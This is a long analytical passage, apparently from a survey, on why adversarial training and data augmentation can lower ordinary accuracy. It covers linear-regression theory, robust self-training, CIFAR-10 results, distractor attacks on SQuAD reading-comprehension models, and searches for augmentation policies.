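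The ordinary error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the truth on new inputs. Suppose the inputs average zero and are uncorrelated, with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the first two. Both estimators get the third weight right, so for learned weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the error is

$$\lambda_1(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda_2\,\theta_2^2.$$

| Training examples | Learned weights | Error with variances 1 and 9 | Error with variances 1 and 1 |
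|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases, the model previously predicted 0 for the added example and now fits it exactly. The first weight has moved halfway to its true value, and the second has moved away from its true value by the same amount. When the second input varies much more than the first, an error in its weight adds more to the ordinary error, which rises from 1 to 2.5. With equal variances, the ordinary error falls from 1 to 0.5. For these true weights, the added example raises the ordinary error whenever the second input's variance is more than three times the first's.

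One more ordinary example can remove the harm entirely. Suppose the original data also include (0, 1, 0), whose target is 0. Without the added example, the learned weights are still 0, 0 and 1, and the error is still 1. Since (0, 1, 0) fixes the second weight at 0, including the added example forces the first weight to be 1, and the error falls to zero.

### Theorem 1 and safe augmentation

The general result covers any number of inputs and any correctly labelled extra examples. Let $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ be the weights learned from the original data, $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$ those learned after augmentation and $\theta^\star$ the true weights. Define

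$$v = \hat\theta_{\text{aug}} - \hat\theta_{\text{std}}, \qquad w = \theta^\star - \hat\theta_{\text{aug}},$$

so that $v$ is what the extra examples changed and $w$ is what the model still has wrong. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together, and let $L$ be the ordinary error. Theorem 1 states that

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v.$$

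The term $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the reduction in error from fitting the extra examples, and it is never negative. The term $2w^\top \Sigma v$ can be negative, and then it represents the added error from moving other weights in the wrong direction. In the example with variances 1 and 9, $v$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $w$ is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The first term is 2.5 and the second is −4, so the error rises by 1.5. With equal variances, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, so the error falls by 0.5.

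Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions, each of which is enough to guarantee that augmentation does not raise the ordinary error:

- The inputs are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. The vectors $v$ and $w$ are always at right angles, so the cost is then zero.
- The original and extra examples together determine every weight, which makes $w$ zero.
- There is only one extra example, and it is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. In the worked example with unequal variances, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both qualify, but the mixture (1, 1, 0) does not.

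They also prove that error can increase greatly only if the true weights have a substantially larger norm than the weights learned from the original data. In other words, the true rule must be more complicated than the one the model would learn without the extra examples. Correct extra examples can do little harm to a model that has already learned nearly all of the true rule from its original data.

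### The staircase

Another of their examples shows how learning something true about one region can make predictions worse elsewhere. The correct function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. Nearly all the data are at whole numbers, where the staircase agrees with a straight line. A model trained on a few ordinary points fits that line, which is correct for nearly all the data.

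The attack moves a training input slightly along its step and keeps the target, so the model has to learn that the function is flat around each training point. If the model fits a smooth curve, the curve stays flat beyond the highest training point while the true staircase keeps climbing, so the predictions get worse with every further step. In the 2019 simulations, this damage disappeared when the training set was large enough to contain every step. At 25,000 examples, training on the shifted points gave a lower error than ordinary training.

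The theory predicts a loss only in some cases. When Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the staircase with a flat line, the robust rule was also the simple one, and training for robustness helped at every sample size.

### Does the loss shrink with more data?

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the prediction on real images by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, the smallest a fortieth of the full set. The gap in ordinary error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, but it did not close. On the full set, it was 1.9 points when the attack could change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 7.9 points in a separate experiment that allowed changes of up to 8. The idea that the gap would reach zero with enough data is an extrapolation.

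Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving ordinary accuracy when there were few examples and reducing it when there were many. The improvement was clearest on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In Raghunathan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the improvement shrank as the training set grew but never turned into a loss, and adversarial and ordinary training ended with the same small error. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each group initialised its networks, but that doesn't explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10.

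The theory of Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues describe as concurrent work, offers a possible reconciliation. It predicts that under weak attacks the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, but that it never disappears if attacks are strong enough to change the true answer. The two groups may have studied different parts of the same curve, though neither tested this.

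### Robust self-training

If the problem is too little data, extra unlabelled data might help, because a model with ordinary training can supply reasonably good labels. Robust self-training works in three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to label a large number of new, unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a second model on both sets, with and without attacks, so that it gives the right answer to each input and keeps that answer when the input is attacked.

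*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one of the papers that introduced the method, used it to improve accuracy under attack. Raghunathan and colleagues studied its effect on ordinary accuracy.

In linear regression, the second model has to fit the labelled examples and give the same prediction for every input and its attacked versions. Among the weights that meet these requirements, it chooses the ones that minimise

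$$(\theta - \hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top \Sigma\,(\theta - \hat\theta_{\text{std}}),$$

which is the average squared difference between its predictions and the first model's on real inputs. The minimum-norm estimator treats all weights alike, whereas this method avoids changing the weights that matter most for ordinary predictions. In the worked example with variances 1 and 9, the first two weights still have to add up to 1, but the method sets them to 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary error falls to 0.1, compared with 1 before augmentation and 2.5 after the usual kind.

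Theorem 2 guarantees that the second model's ordinary error is never higher than the first model's, and that its error under attack equals its ordinary error. The proof assumes that the labels have no noise, that a linear rule is exactly right, that attacks never change the answer, and that there are infinitely many unlabelled inputs.

Practice is less tidy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 in each colour value and 500,000 unlabelled images for the last three methods, accuracy was as follows:

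| Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Self-training without attacks | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Consistency under attack only, on the unlabelled images | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the ordinary accuracy that adversarial training had lost, and it was also more robust. But it used far more images than ordinary training did, so it is fairer to compare it with self-training without attacks, which used the same images and scored 96.4%. Robust self-training scored 4.6 points below that, a smaller loss than the 7.9 points between ordinary and adversarial training.

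The fourth row suggests that unlabelled images alone are not enough. That method required the model only to be consistent under attack, not to match the first model's labels, and the model's ordinary accuracy was lower than after plain adversarial training.

With the weaker attack of up to 2, ordinary accuracy was 94.6% after ordinary training, 92.7% after adversarial training and 95.2% after robust self-training. Robust self-training did better than ordinary training here, although it again had the advantage of extra images. The theory predicts that the method helps most when labelled sets are small, and its improvement over adversarial training was about three times as large with small sets as with large ones.

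### Theory from 2026

Recent work has not settled whether unlimited data would remove the trade-off, and the answer seems to depend on the task. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives an optimistic result for two-class problems in which the classifier can draw any boundary and the attacker can move an input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best robust boundary is then within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the most accurate one, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth. Defending against weak attacks therefore requires only small changes to the boundary.

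They prove a similar result for finite data, but it requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With ten inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, that is $10^{20}$ examples, ignoring constant factors. If the trade-off disappears only with that much data, it could easily be present in every real dataset.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a pessimistic result for models that learn to classify from labelled examples in their input, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Outside one special case, adversarial training raises the ordinary error by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The model's simplicity doesn't explain this increase, because no model could resist the attack better than the adversarially trained one.

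When labels are noisy, more data can make a model less robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that fit their training data exactly, including the random errors in the targets. As the training set grows, more of the points with these fitted errors lie within the attacker's reach, and the error under attack can increase. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. It affects robustness and not ordinary accuracy, but it shows how much depends on Raghunathan's assumption of perfect labels.

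Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, drop that assumption. Their formula for the test error of networks in which only the last layer is trained allows noisy targets and augmentation that changes the answer. In their simulations, augmentation often made predictions much less dependent on the particular training sample without steadily adding systematic error. But the formula requires the augmentation to vary smoothly with the data, and distractor programs probably don't, since changing one word of a question can produce a different distractor or none.

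Research on images still treats the loss as unsolved. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) calls it persistent but credits unlabelled data with reducing it. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlabelled data can close the gap in a simple model with bell-shaped classes, but proposes another cause for real networks. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, weakening the attacks on training images near the decision boundary improved ordinary accuracy and hardly changed robustness. The paper concludes that full-strength attacks on these images complicate the boundary for no gain. A shortage of data could still contribute to the loss, but this result suggests that changing the attacks may help too, in addition to collecting more examples.

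### From regression to reading

Theorem 1 requires the extra examples to have correct targets, but they don't have to be close to the originals. It therefore matters less that a distractor adds a whole sentence, while a change to pixels can be tiny. A language model turns each passage and question into numbers, and a passage with a distractor is another point in the space of those numbers.

The same mechanism might affect a reading comprehension model that chooses between sentences using two cues: how many words a sentence shares with the question and whether the names match. Suppose a distractor wins because it shares so many words. The attacked training example shows that the distractor's total score was too high, but not how much to adjust each cue. The model could learn to give more weight to matching names or less weight to shared words. Either change could defeat the distractor, but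 giving less weight to shared words harms accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions, where that cue usually works. Enough varied ordinary examples would correct the mistake.

Assuming that the labels are correct is harder to justify for text, because some attacks use doubtful paraphrases and altered questions. The assumption is closer to true for AddSent, since nearly all the distractors that Jia and Liang checked were valid.

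A fine-tuned language model is also not a minimum-norm regression, though the two may be related. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning can be described by kernel regression, which here means linear regression on features that describe how the network's output would respond to small changes in its pretrained weights. Across 14 language tasks, kernel regression often described the training well when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses the same approximation to estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions.

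Theorem 1 applies to any fixed set of features, so it could in principle describe this kind of fine-tuning. It is doubtful that it describes the models in most SQuAD experiments. Those models learn to mark the start and end of an answer, usually with a newly added output layer, and their features may change a good deal as they train on tens of thousands of examples. They also choose among spans instead of predicting a number.

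### The nearest tests in language

The closest evidence comes from counterfactual augmentation, in which people edit an example slightly so that its correct answer changes. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) combines a simplified theory with data from natural language inference and question answering. When the edits changed only one of the features that determine the answer, they could prevent the model from learning the others. For example, a model trained on one kind of edit may focus on the words those edits change and do worse on other kinds. As in Raghunathan's theory, the examples are correct but incomplete. However, the failures are on other edited examples, not on ordinary questions.

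Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, controlled for the amount of training data in natural language inference. Models trained with the edited examples generalised no better than models trained on unedited sets of similar size, and were sometimes less robust. The paper also cites a 2020 reading comprehension study in which Khashabi and colleagues found little benefit after controlling for dataset size and cost.

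The quantity of added examples matters too. In the language experiments of *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), adding examples that contradict a model's shortcut often hurt before it helped. When these examples made up about 1% of the training data or less, models tended to switch to a new shortcut instead of learning the intended feature. This fits the idea that a few correct examples can eliminate one bad rule but leave another. It also fits the first explanation, in which the model learns a pattern in the additions.

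Testing this explanation requires changing the amount of ordinary data while holding the adversarial share fixed, which neither of two question-answering studies did. In *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024), retraining on SQuAD 1.1 slightly improved performance when adversarial examples made up less than 30% of the training data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh varied the training mixture and the model size.

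Existing results show that the amount of data can't be the only factor. SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA both have more than 100,000 questions, yet Maharana and Bansal's augmentation reduced performance by 2.3 points on one and hardly at all on the other. Theorem 1 allows for this difference because the loss also depends on $\Sigma$ and on what the model has already learned. But without a way to measure those for a language model, we can't use the theorem to predict on which dataset performance will drop.

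A simple, direct test would be to train one architecture on, say, 5%, 20% and 100% of SQuAD, each time with and without one distractor example per original, keeping the number of training steps the same within each pair. If limited data causes the loss, the gap in ordinary F1 between the two models should shrink steadily as the dataset grows. A gap that stayed the same would count against this explanation.

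Robust self-training would further test this explanation, but nobody seems to have tried it against distractors. *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* (2024) describes a text-classification method with the same name, but it addresses a shortage of labels, not attacks. The most similar method for text is probably the one in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), which trains a model to give consistent predictions when the numerical vectors representing the input words change slightly. This method uses unlabelled text and improved ordinary accuracy on several classification tasks, whereas training for consistency alone reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

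Question answering has an extra difficulty because few unanswered questions are available, even though unlabelled passages are plentiful. The synthetic-question pipeline built on Bartolo's data addresses this by generating questions and choosing their answers by a vote among several models. Adding distractors to the passages and training on the voted answers would come close to robust self-training.

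## Fourth explanation: the model lacks size or information

Robustness and ordinary accuracy may conflict only in models that cannot make the distinctions both require. A model may be too small to represent a more complicated rule, or its inputs may leave out something the rule depends on. For example, if a model cannot tell "domestic" from "foreign", penalising it for choosing a distractor about foreign television cannot teach it to reject the sentence because of that word. It can only learn to rely less on matching words, and then it misses some ordinary answers. A larger model, or one with more information, could reject the distractor and still find those answers. If this explanation is right, the loss of ordinary accuracy should shrink as models gain size or information, even with the same training data.

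### When simple classifiers can't be robust

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that this can happen. In one of its examples, the label is +1 or −1, and each input equals the label 51% of the time and its opposite otherwise. With 10,000 inputs, their sum has the same sign as the label about 98% of the time. But the sum is typically only about 200 from zero, and an attacker who can shift every input by 0.5 can move it by 5,000.

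Using fewer inputs makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. A classifier that uses one input is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.5 can't change the sign of 1. With three inputs, ordinary accuracy rises to 51.5%, but accuracy under attack falls to 13%, because the classifier is then right only if all three inputs are right. Rounding every input to +1 or −1 first would undo the attack and remove the trade-off, but a classifier that only adds up its inputs can't do this.

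Experiments on images had already suggested that a network's size matters. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits. Even small networks learned the task with ordinary training, but when trained against a strong attack, they gave every image the same label. Larger networks could learn from the attacked images. Size may not be enough, however, since Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fitted all its training images, with and without the attack, and still lost accuracy on new ones.

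### Synonyms and antonyms as extra inputs

In 2018, Wang and Bansal tested the effect of missing information. Their model represented words as vectors learned from the words' contexts. Antonyms appear in similar contexts, so these vectors separate them poorly, and AddSent uses antonyms to build distractors. Wang and Bansal therefore used WordNet to give the model two extra yes-or-no inputs for each word. For each question word, the inputs record whether the passage contains a synonym and whether it contains an antonym. For each passage word, they record the same about the question.

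They trained the model with and without these features, and with and without examples from AddSentDiverse, their more varied version of AddSent. These are the F1 scores:

| WordNet features | Adversarial training | Ordinary | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| No | Yes | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| Yes | No | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Yes | Yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary F1 by 1.16 points without the features and by 0.13 points with them. Wang and Bansal don't report repeated runs, but the difference is probably too large to be noise. When NVIDIA trained a later model on SQuAD with five random seeds, the standard deviation of its F1 was 0.14.

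The features improved ordinary accuracy only in combination with adversarial examples. Wang and Bansal attribute this to SQuAD having too few misleading sentences to teach a model what the antonym input means, a gap that distractors fill. They say the same about robustness, but their table doesn't support that, because the features raised the AddSent score by about two points whether or not the model had trained on distractors.

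The features removed nearly all of the loss in ordinary accuracy, which is also puzzling because most distractors don't depend on antonyms. Jia and Liang examined 100 distractors that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17. WordNet is little help with most names. When Wang and Bansal's final model still took an answer from a distractor, the distractor usually had a changed name or was so malformed that it did answer the question. Perhaps the synonym feature accounted for much of the improvement on ordinary questions, by helping the model recognise an answer sentence worded differently from the question. Wang and Bansal did not test the two features separately.

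Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, used WordNet differently. Their Knowledge Aided Reader treats two words as connected if a short chain of WordNet relations links them, such as the one from "keratin" through "feather" and "bird" to "parrot". In one layer, each passage word can draw information only from passage words connected to it. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that, of the models it compared, this reader had the smallest gap between ordinary and AddSent scores, although the reader had trained only on SQuAD.

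A model can become more robust by using WordNet, without adversarial examples, perhaps because the connections between words are built into its structure and it doesn't have to learn when to use them. The model records only that two words are connected, not how, so the gain can't come from recognising antonyms. Wang and Jiang did not train it on distractors, so their results don't show how much ordinary accuracy it would lose if they did.

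### ELECTRA at two sizes

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's 2026 study appears to be the most direct test of size in reading comprehension. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters, for three epochs on mixtures of SQuAD and AddSent examples. They then trained ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters, on the mixture that had worked best. The scores are exact match:

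| Model | AddSent share of training data | AddSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | none | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| ELECTRA-small | 10% | 64.78 | 63.54 |
| ELECTRA-small | 20% | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| ELECTRA-small | 30% | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| ELECTRA-small | 40% | 47.02 | 48.82 |
| ELECTRA-small | 50% | 45.62 | 44.87 |
| ELECTRA-base | none | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| ELECTRA-base | 20% | 88.43 | 89.97 |

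With a 20% share, the small model gained 12.6 points on AddSent but lost 15.3 on ordinary questions. The larger model gained 19.5 points on AddSent and 4.5 on ordinary questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small model lacked the capacity to learn both tasks and that a larger model removes the trade-off.

Some of their results don't fit this conclusion well. Above a 20% share, the small model scored lower on AddSent than it had with no adversarial training. If it were losing ordinary accuracy because it was learning the attack, its AddSent score should have risen. They also added 715 examples of four new kinds of distractor to the 20% mixture. ELECTRA-small gained 3.8 points on ordinary questions and lost 3.1 on AddSent, which they took as further evidence of limited capacity. But the same addition lowered both of ELECTRA-base's scores, by 2.1 and 2.3 points, so a lack of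 parameters doesn't obviously explain the result.

### Entity-aware contrastive training

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh then tried to teach ELECTRA-base to separate the right name or date from others of the same type. By their count, this kind of confusion accounted for 29.9% of ELECTRA-small's errors on AddSent before adversarial training. Their method uses a program that recognises names, dates and other entities:

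1. When the answer is an entity, the program finds up to five other entities of the same type in the passage.
2. The model scores each candidate by adding its scores for the first and last word of the span.
3. An extra training loss penalises the model when a wrong candidate scores close to the right one or above it.

If $s$ is the score of the right answer and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the scores of the wrong candidates, the extra loss is equal to

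$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,s_i - s}\Big).$$

One passage says that a company was founded in 1998 and acquired in 2015, and that the deal was completed in 2016. The question asks when the acquisition took place. If the model gives 2015 a score of 5, 1998 a score of 4 and 2016 a score of 2, the loss is 0.35. If the score of 1998 falls to 1, the loss drops to 0.07. The ordinary question-answering loss compares the right answer with every position in the passage, while this loss focuses on the wrong answers that are easiest to mistake for the right one. The total loss weights the two equally and counts examples with many entities 2.5 times as much as others.

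The entity-aware method raised AddSent exact match from 88.43 to 89.89 and ordinary exact match from 89.97 to 90.73. A similar method focused on negation gained only 0.50 and 0.10 points. The entity-aware run also used a higher learning rate and 20% more examples, so the new loss may not explain the whole gain.

### Overlap between the training and test questions

All these scores may be too high, because the models may have trained on questions they were tested on. Jia and Liang built the AddSent test set from 1,000 questions in SQuAD's development set. When they retrained BiDAF, they made new distractors for SQuAD's training set, so the training data did not overlap with AddSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh instead trained on part of AddSent.

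Most AddSent questions come in several versions with different distractors, and *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020) counts 3,560 examples in all. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report training on 1,779 of these, about half. They don't give the size of the test portion, but fifteen of the sixteen AddSent scores in their tables correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 1,780. For instance, 66.57% is 1,185 out of 1,780. Fewer than one in five scores would match by chance, so they almost certainly tested on the other half. The exception, ELECTRA-base's 68.90 before adversarial training, may come from a different set of examples.

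If they split the examples at random, many questions have versions on both sides. For a test example whose question has $k$ versions, the probability that at least one of the others is in the training half is about

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1},$$

or 88% when $k$ is 4. The model could then answer by remembering the question, without learning anything about distractors. Splitting by question would prevent this, but the paper doesn't explain how they made the split. It may not have been random. In their error analysis, ELECTRA-small answered 41.3% of all 3,560 examples correctly before adversarial training, yet the baseline in the table above is 53.99%. A random half would not differ by that much, so either the halves were not alike or the two analyses used different models or scoring.

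The overlap within AddSent could explain only part of the 4.5-point rise on ordinary questions. AddSent's 1,000 questions are 9.5% of the development set, so even if ELECTRA-base learned the answers to all of them, its ordinary score would rise by only about 1.4 points.

The SQuAD part of the mixture is a bigger concern. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh describe one version of the training data as 2,495 AddSent examples plus 10,570 SQuAD examples. The SQuAD development set, on which they measured ordinary accuracy, also has 10,570 examples. If these are the same examples, the model trained on every question in its ordinary test, and its ordinary and adversarial scores are both inflated, since the AddSent questions also come from that set.

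Other results for the same model make this more likely. *ELECTRA* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports 84.5 exact match for ELECTRA-base after training on SQuAD and 89.7 for a version three times as large. NVIDIA's five runs of a base-sized model with longer pretraining averaged 87.02. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's baseline of 85.46 is in line with these figures, but 89.97 is higher than even the larger version's score. Their mixture was also small. Bartolo and colleagues' BERT-large, trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions, reached only 82.7 on the more lenient F1 scale.

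This evidence is strong but circumstantial. The paper never states whether the 10,570 examples came from the training set or the development set, and elsewhere it gives 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture. If there was an overlap, it would probably have helped the larger model more, because larger models tend to memorise examples in fewer passes. That alone could make a trade-off seem to disappear as models get larger.

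### A small model or a short training run?

ELECTRA-small's large loss may also have more to do with training than with size. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh started ELECTRA-base from the general pretrained model, not from one already trained on SQuAD. If they did the same with ELECTRA-small, the mixtures were its only question-answering training data. It would then have trained on about 39,000 examples, counting repeats (three epochs of about 13,000), compared with about 175,000 under the baseline recipe they describe (two epochs of SQuAD's nearly 88,000 training examples). Shorter training would explain why ordinary accuracy fell by 14.6 points when 10% of the examples were attacked and by only 0.7 more when 20% were.

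Training set size might also explain the collapse at higher shares. The researchers had a limited number of AddSent examples, so the simplest way to raise the share would have been to use fewer SQuAD examples. If every mixture contained the same 1,780 AddSent examples, a 10% mixture would contain about 16,000 SQuAD examples and a 50% mixture only 1,780. The paper gives no totals for the five mixtures, and this reconstruction doesn't match the 10,570 SQuAD examples it reports for one 20% mixture. But a shrinking training set would lower both scores, as happened above 20%.

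Small ELECTRA models also seem to need more intensive training than larger ones. *ELECTRA* fine-tuned the small model at a learning rate of 0.0003 and the base model at 0.0001. *Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection* (2021) trained small models on SQuAD for five epochs and base models for two. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-base on its mixture at 0.00002 and don't report the rate for ELECTRA-small's mixtures. If they used the same low rate for ELECTRA-small, three epochs were probably too few.

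The same small model did much better with more data. *Power in Numbers* trained ELECTRA-small on 64,280 SQuAD examples, using GPT-3.5 to write the distractors. Trained without distractors, the model scored 83.9 F1 on ordinary questions and 29.3 when the passage ended with one distractor. Trained with one distractor in every passage, it scored 84.2 on the same attack, so it was large enough to learn to ignore distractors, at least in that position. Models trained with four or five distractors per passage scored above 75 F1 both on ordinary questions and on passages with one to five distractors at the end.

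That is still a loss of up to nine points on ordinary questions, but these models had no unaltered examples in their training data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh saw a larger loss with 80% of their examples unaltered. Training ELECTRA-small for the same number of steps on the same number of SQuAD examples, without distractors, would show how much of that loss came from the attacked examples. Their paper doesn't include this control.

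### Other comparisons across model sizes

Recent comparisons of language models show no steady benefit from size, though they measure robustness without adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on three reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust across attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed vulnerability more favorably in larger GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa models than in smaller ones. Before fine-tuning, however, attacks succeeded less often on larger BERT and RoBERTa models and more often on larger GPT-2 models.

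Size may matter more once a model trains on attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), adversarially trained image classifiers generally kept getting more robust as they got larger, while without that training a medium size was the most robust, as with the reward models. This result doesn't show whether larger models lose less ordinary accuracy.

Pretraining is another possible source of the missing information. *Models in the Loop* (2021) found ELECTRA much more robust to AddSent than RoBERTa when both were fine-tuned only on SQuAD. ELECTRA is pretrained to detect words that another model has swapped into a text, a task somewhat like spotting the altered words in a distractor. Bartolo and colleagues' results also fit this idea. When they added human-written adversarial questions to SQuAD, ordinary F1 rose slightly for BERT and RoBERTa but fell slightly for BiDAF, which has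 no comparable pretraining and is also much smaller.

But large pretrained models can still lose accuracy. Si and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters as ELECTRA-base, lost 1.6 to 3.7 points on ordinary RACE questions after adversarial training. Size alone also can't explain why Maharana and Bansal's RoBERTa-base lost accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 but hardly any on NewsQA, although the two datasets may require different amounts of capacity.

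## Choosing which adversarial examples to add

Most of the accuracy losses measured so far come from fixed recipes, which use either one attack or an even mixture of several. Jia and Liang warned in 2017 that adversarial training needs more care to keep the model from overfitting the adversary. One way to do this is to choose which attacked examples to add. If some choice protects the model without lowering ordinary accuracy, the loss comes from particular mixtures rather than from robustness itself. Maharana and Bansal searched for such mixtures automatically and found some that removed the loss, but they did not report how well the resulting models withstand attacks.

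### The space of policies

An augmentation policy sets the probability of applying each kind of attack to a training example. In the first version of the search, a policy consists of smaller units called sub-policies. Each sub-policy has three parts:

- one of the four attacks that add a distractor (AddSentDiverse, AddKSentDiverse, AddAnswerPosition or InvalidateAnswer), or none;
- one of the two rephrasing attacks (PerturbAnswer or PerturbQuestion), or none;
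- one of six equally spaced probabilities between 0 and 1.

That gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 possible sub-policies. A policy contains three of them, so there are $90^3$, or 729,000, policies. For each training question, the program picks one of the three sub-policies at random and applies it with the stated probability, so each question gets at most one adversarial version.

The search allows combined attacks because they lower the model's score more than single attacks do. RoBERTa-base scored 65.50 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 under AddSentDiverse and 50.71 when PerturbAnswer also rephrased the sentence containing the answer. Two distractors and a rephrased question together reduced F1 to 31.56.

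Testing a policy means training a model on it, so nobody could try them all. The search instead repeats a loop:

1. Sample a policy.
2. Apply it to the training set and add the attacked examples to the originals.
3. Train the reading comprehension model on the enlarged set for two epochs, starting from a model already trained on the unaltered data.
4. Measure F1 on development questions, which serves as the reward.
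5. Use the reward to update the search method, then sample again.

The goal is higher accuracy on the kind of development questions used to compute the reward. To improve SQuAD accuracy, Maharana and Bansal computed the reward on SQuAD questions. To improve accuracy on news articles or in German, they still trained on SQuAD but computed the reward on questions from the target domain or language.

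### AutoAugment and BayesAugment

They compared two ways of running this loop. AutoAugment, a method from image recognition, uses a small neural network called a controller to assign a probability to each option in each sub-policy and then draw a policy. When a policy earns a high reward, a reinforcement-learning rule makes the controller more likely to repeat those choices. This takes many trials. The searches ran for more than 1,000 iterations and up to six days, even with DistilRoBERTa, which has 40% fewer parameters than RoBERTa-base.

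The substitution assumes that the best policy for the small model also suits the large one. DistilRoBERTa scored 73.29 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with RoBERTa-base's 81.17. If model size affects the loss, the two models may well need different mixtures.

BayesAugment drops the sub-policies. It has twelve probabilities, one for each attack or permitted combination, and each can take any value from 0 to 1. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from a few noisy measurements, stands in for the expensive training runs. For any set of probabilities $x$, it gives a predicted F1, $\mu(x)$, and an uncertainty, $\sigma(x)$. The next trial uses the $x$ that maximises

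$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\kappa$ controls how much the search favours unexplored mixtures. Suppose that one mixture has a predicted F1 of 81.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 81.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\kappa = 2$, their values are 81.7 and 82.2, so the search tries the second mixture, which has more room to turn out better than expected.

BayesAugment needed about 100 trials, which took 36 to 48 hours on two graphics cards. It used a tenth of AutoAugment's computation, so Maharana and Bansal could train RoBERTa-base itself during the search.

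### Test results

They ran a separate search for each target, so the searched models differ from row to row in the table below. The scores are F1 on the test sets. For the three languages, a program translated the questions and passages into English and mapped the model's answers back.

| Trained on | Tested on | Baseline | Even mixture | AutoAugment | BayesAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 80.64 | 78.42 | 81.06 | 80.88 |
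| NewsQA | NewsQA | 57.02 | 57.21 | 59.09 | 57.63 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | 44.95 | 46.30 | 46.82 | 48.95 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | 36.01 | 37.83 | 37.88 | 40.99 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | German | 57.56 | 58.27 | not run | 59.02 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Russian | 60.81 | 61.87 | not run | 63.03 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Turkish | 40.49 | 41.04 | not run | 41.95 |

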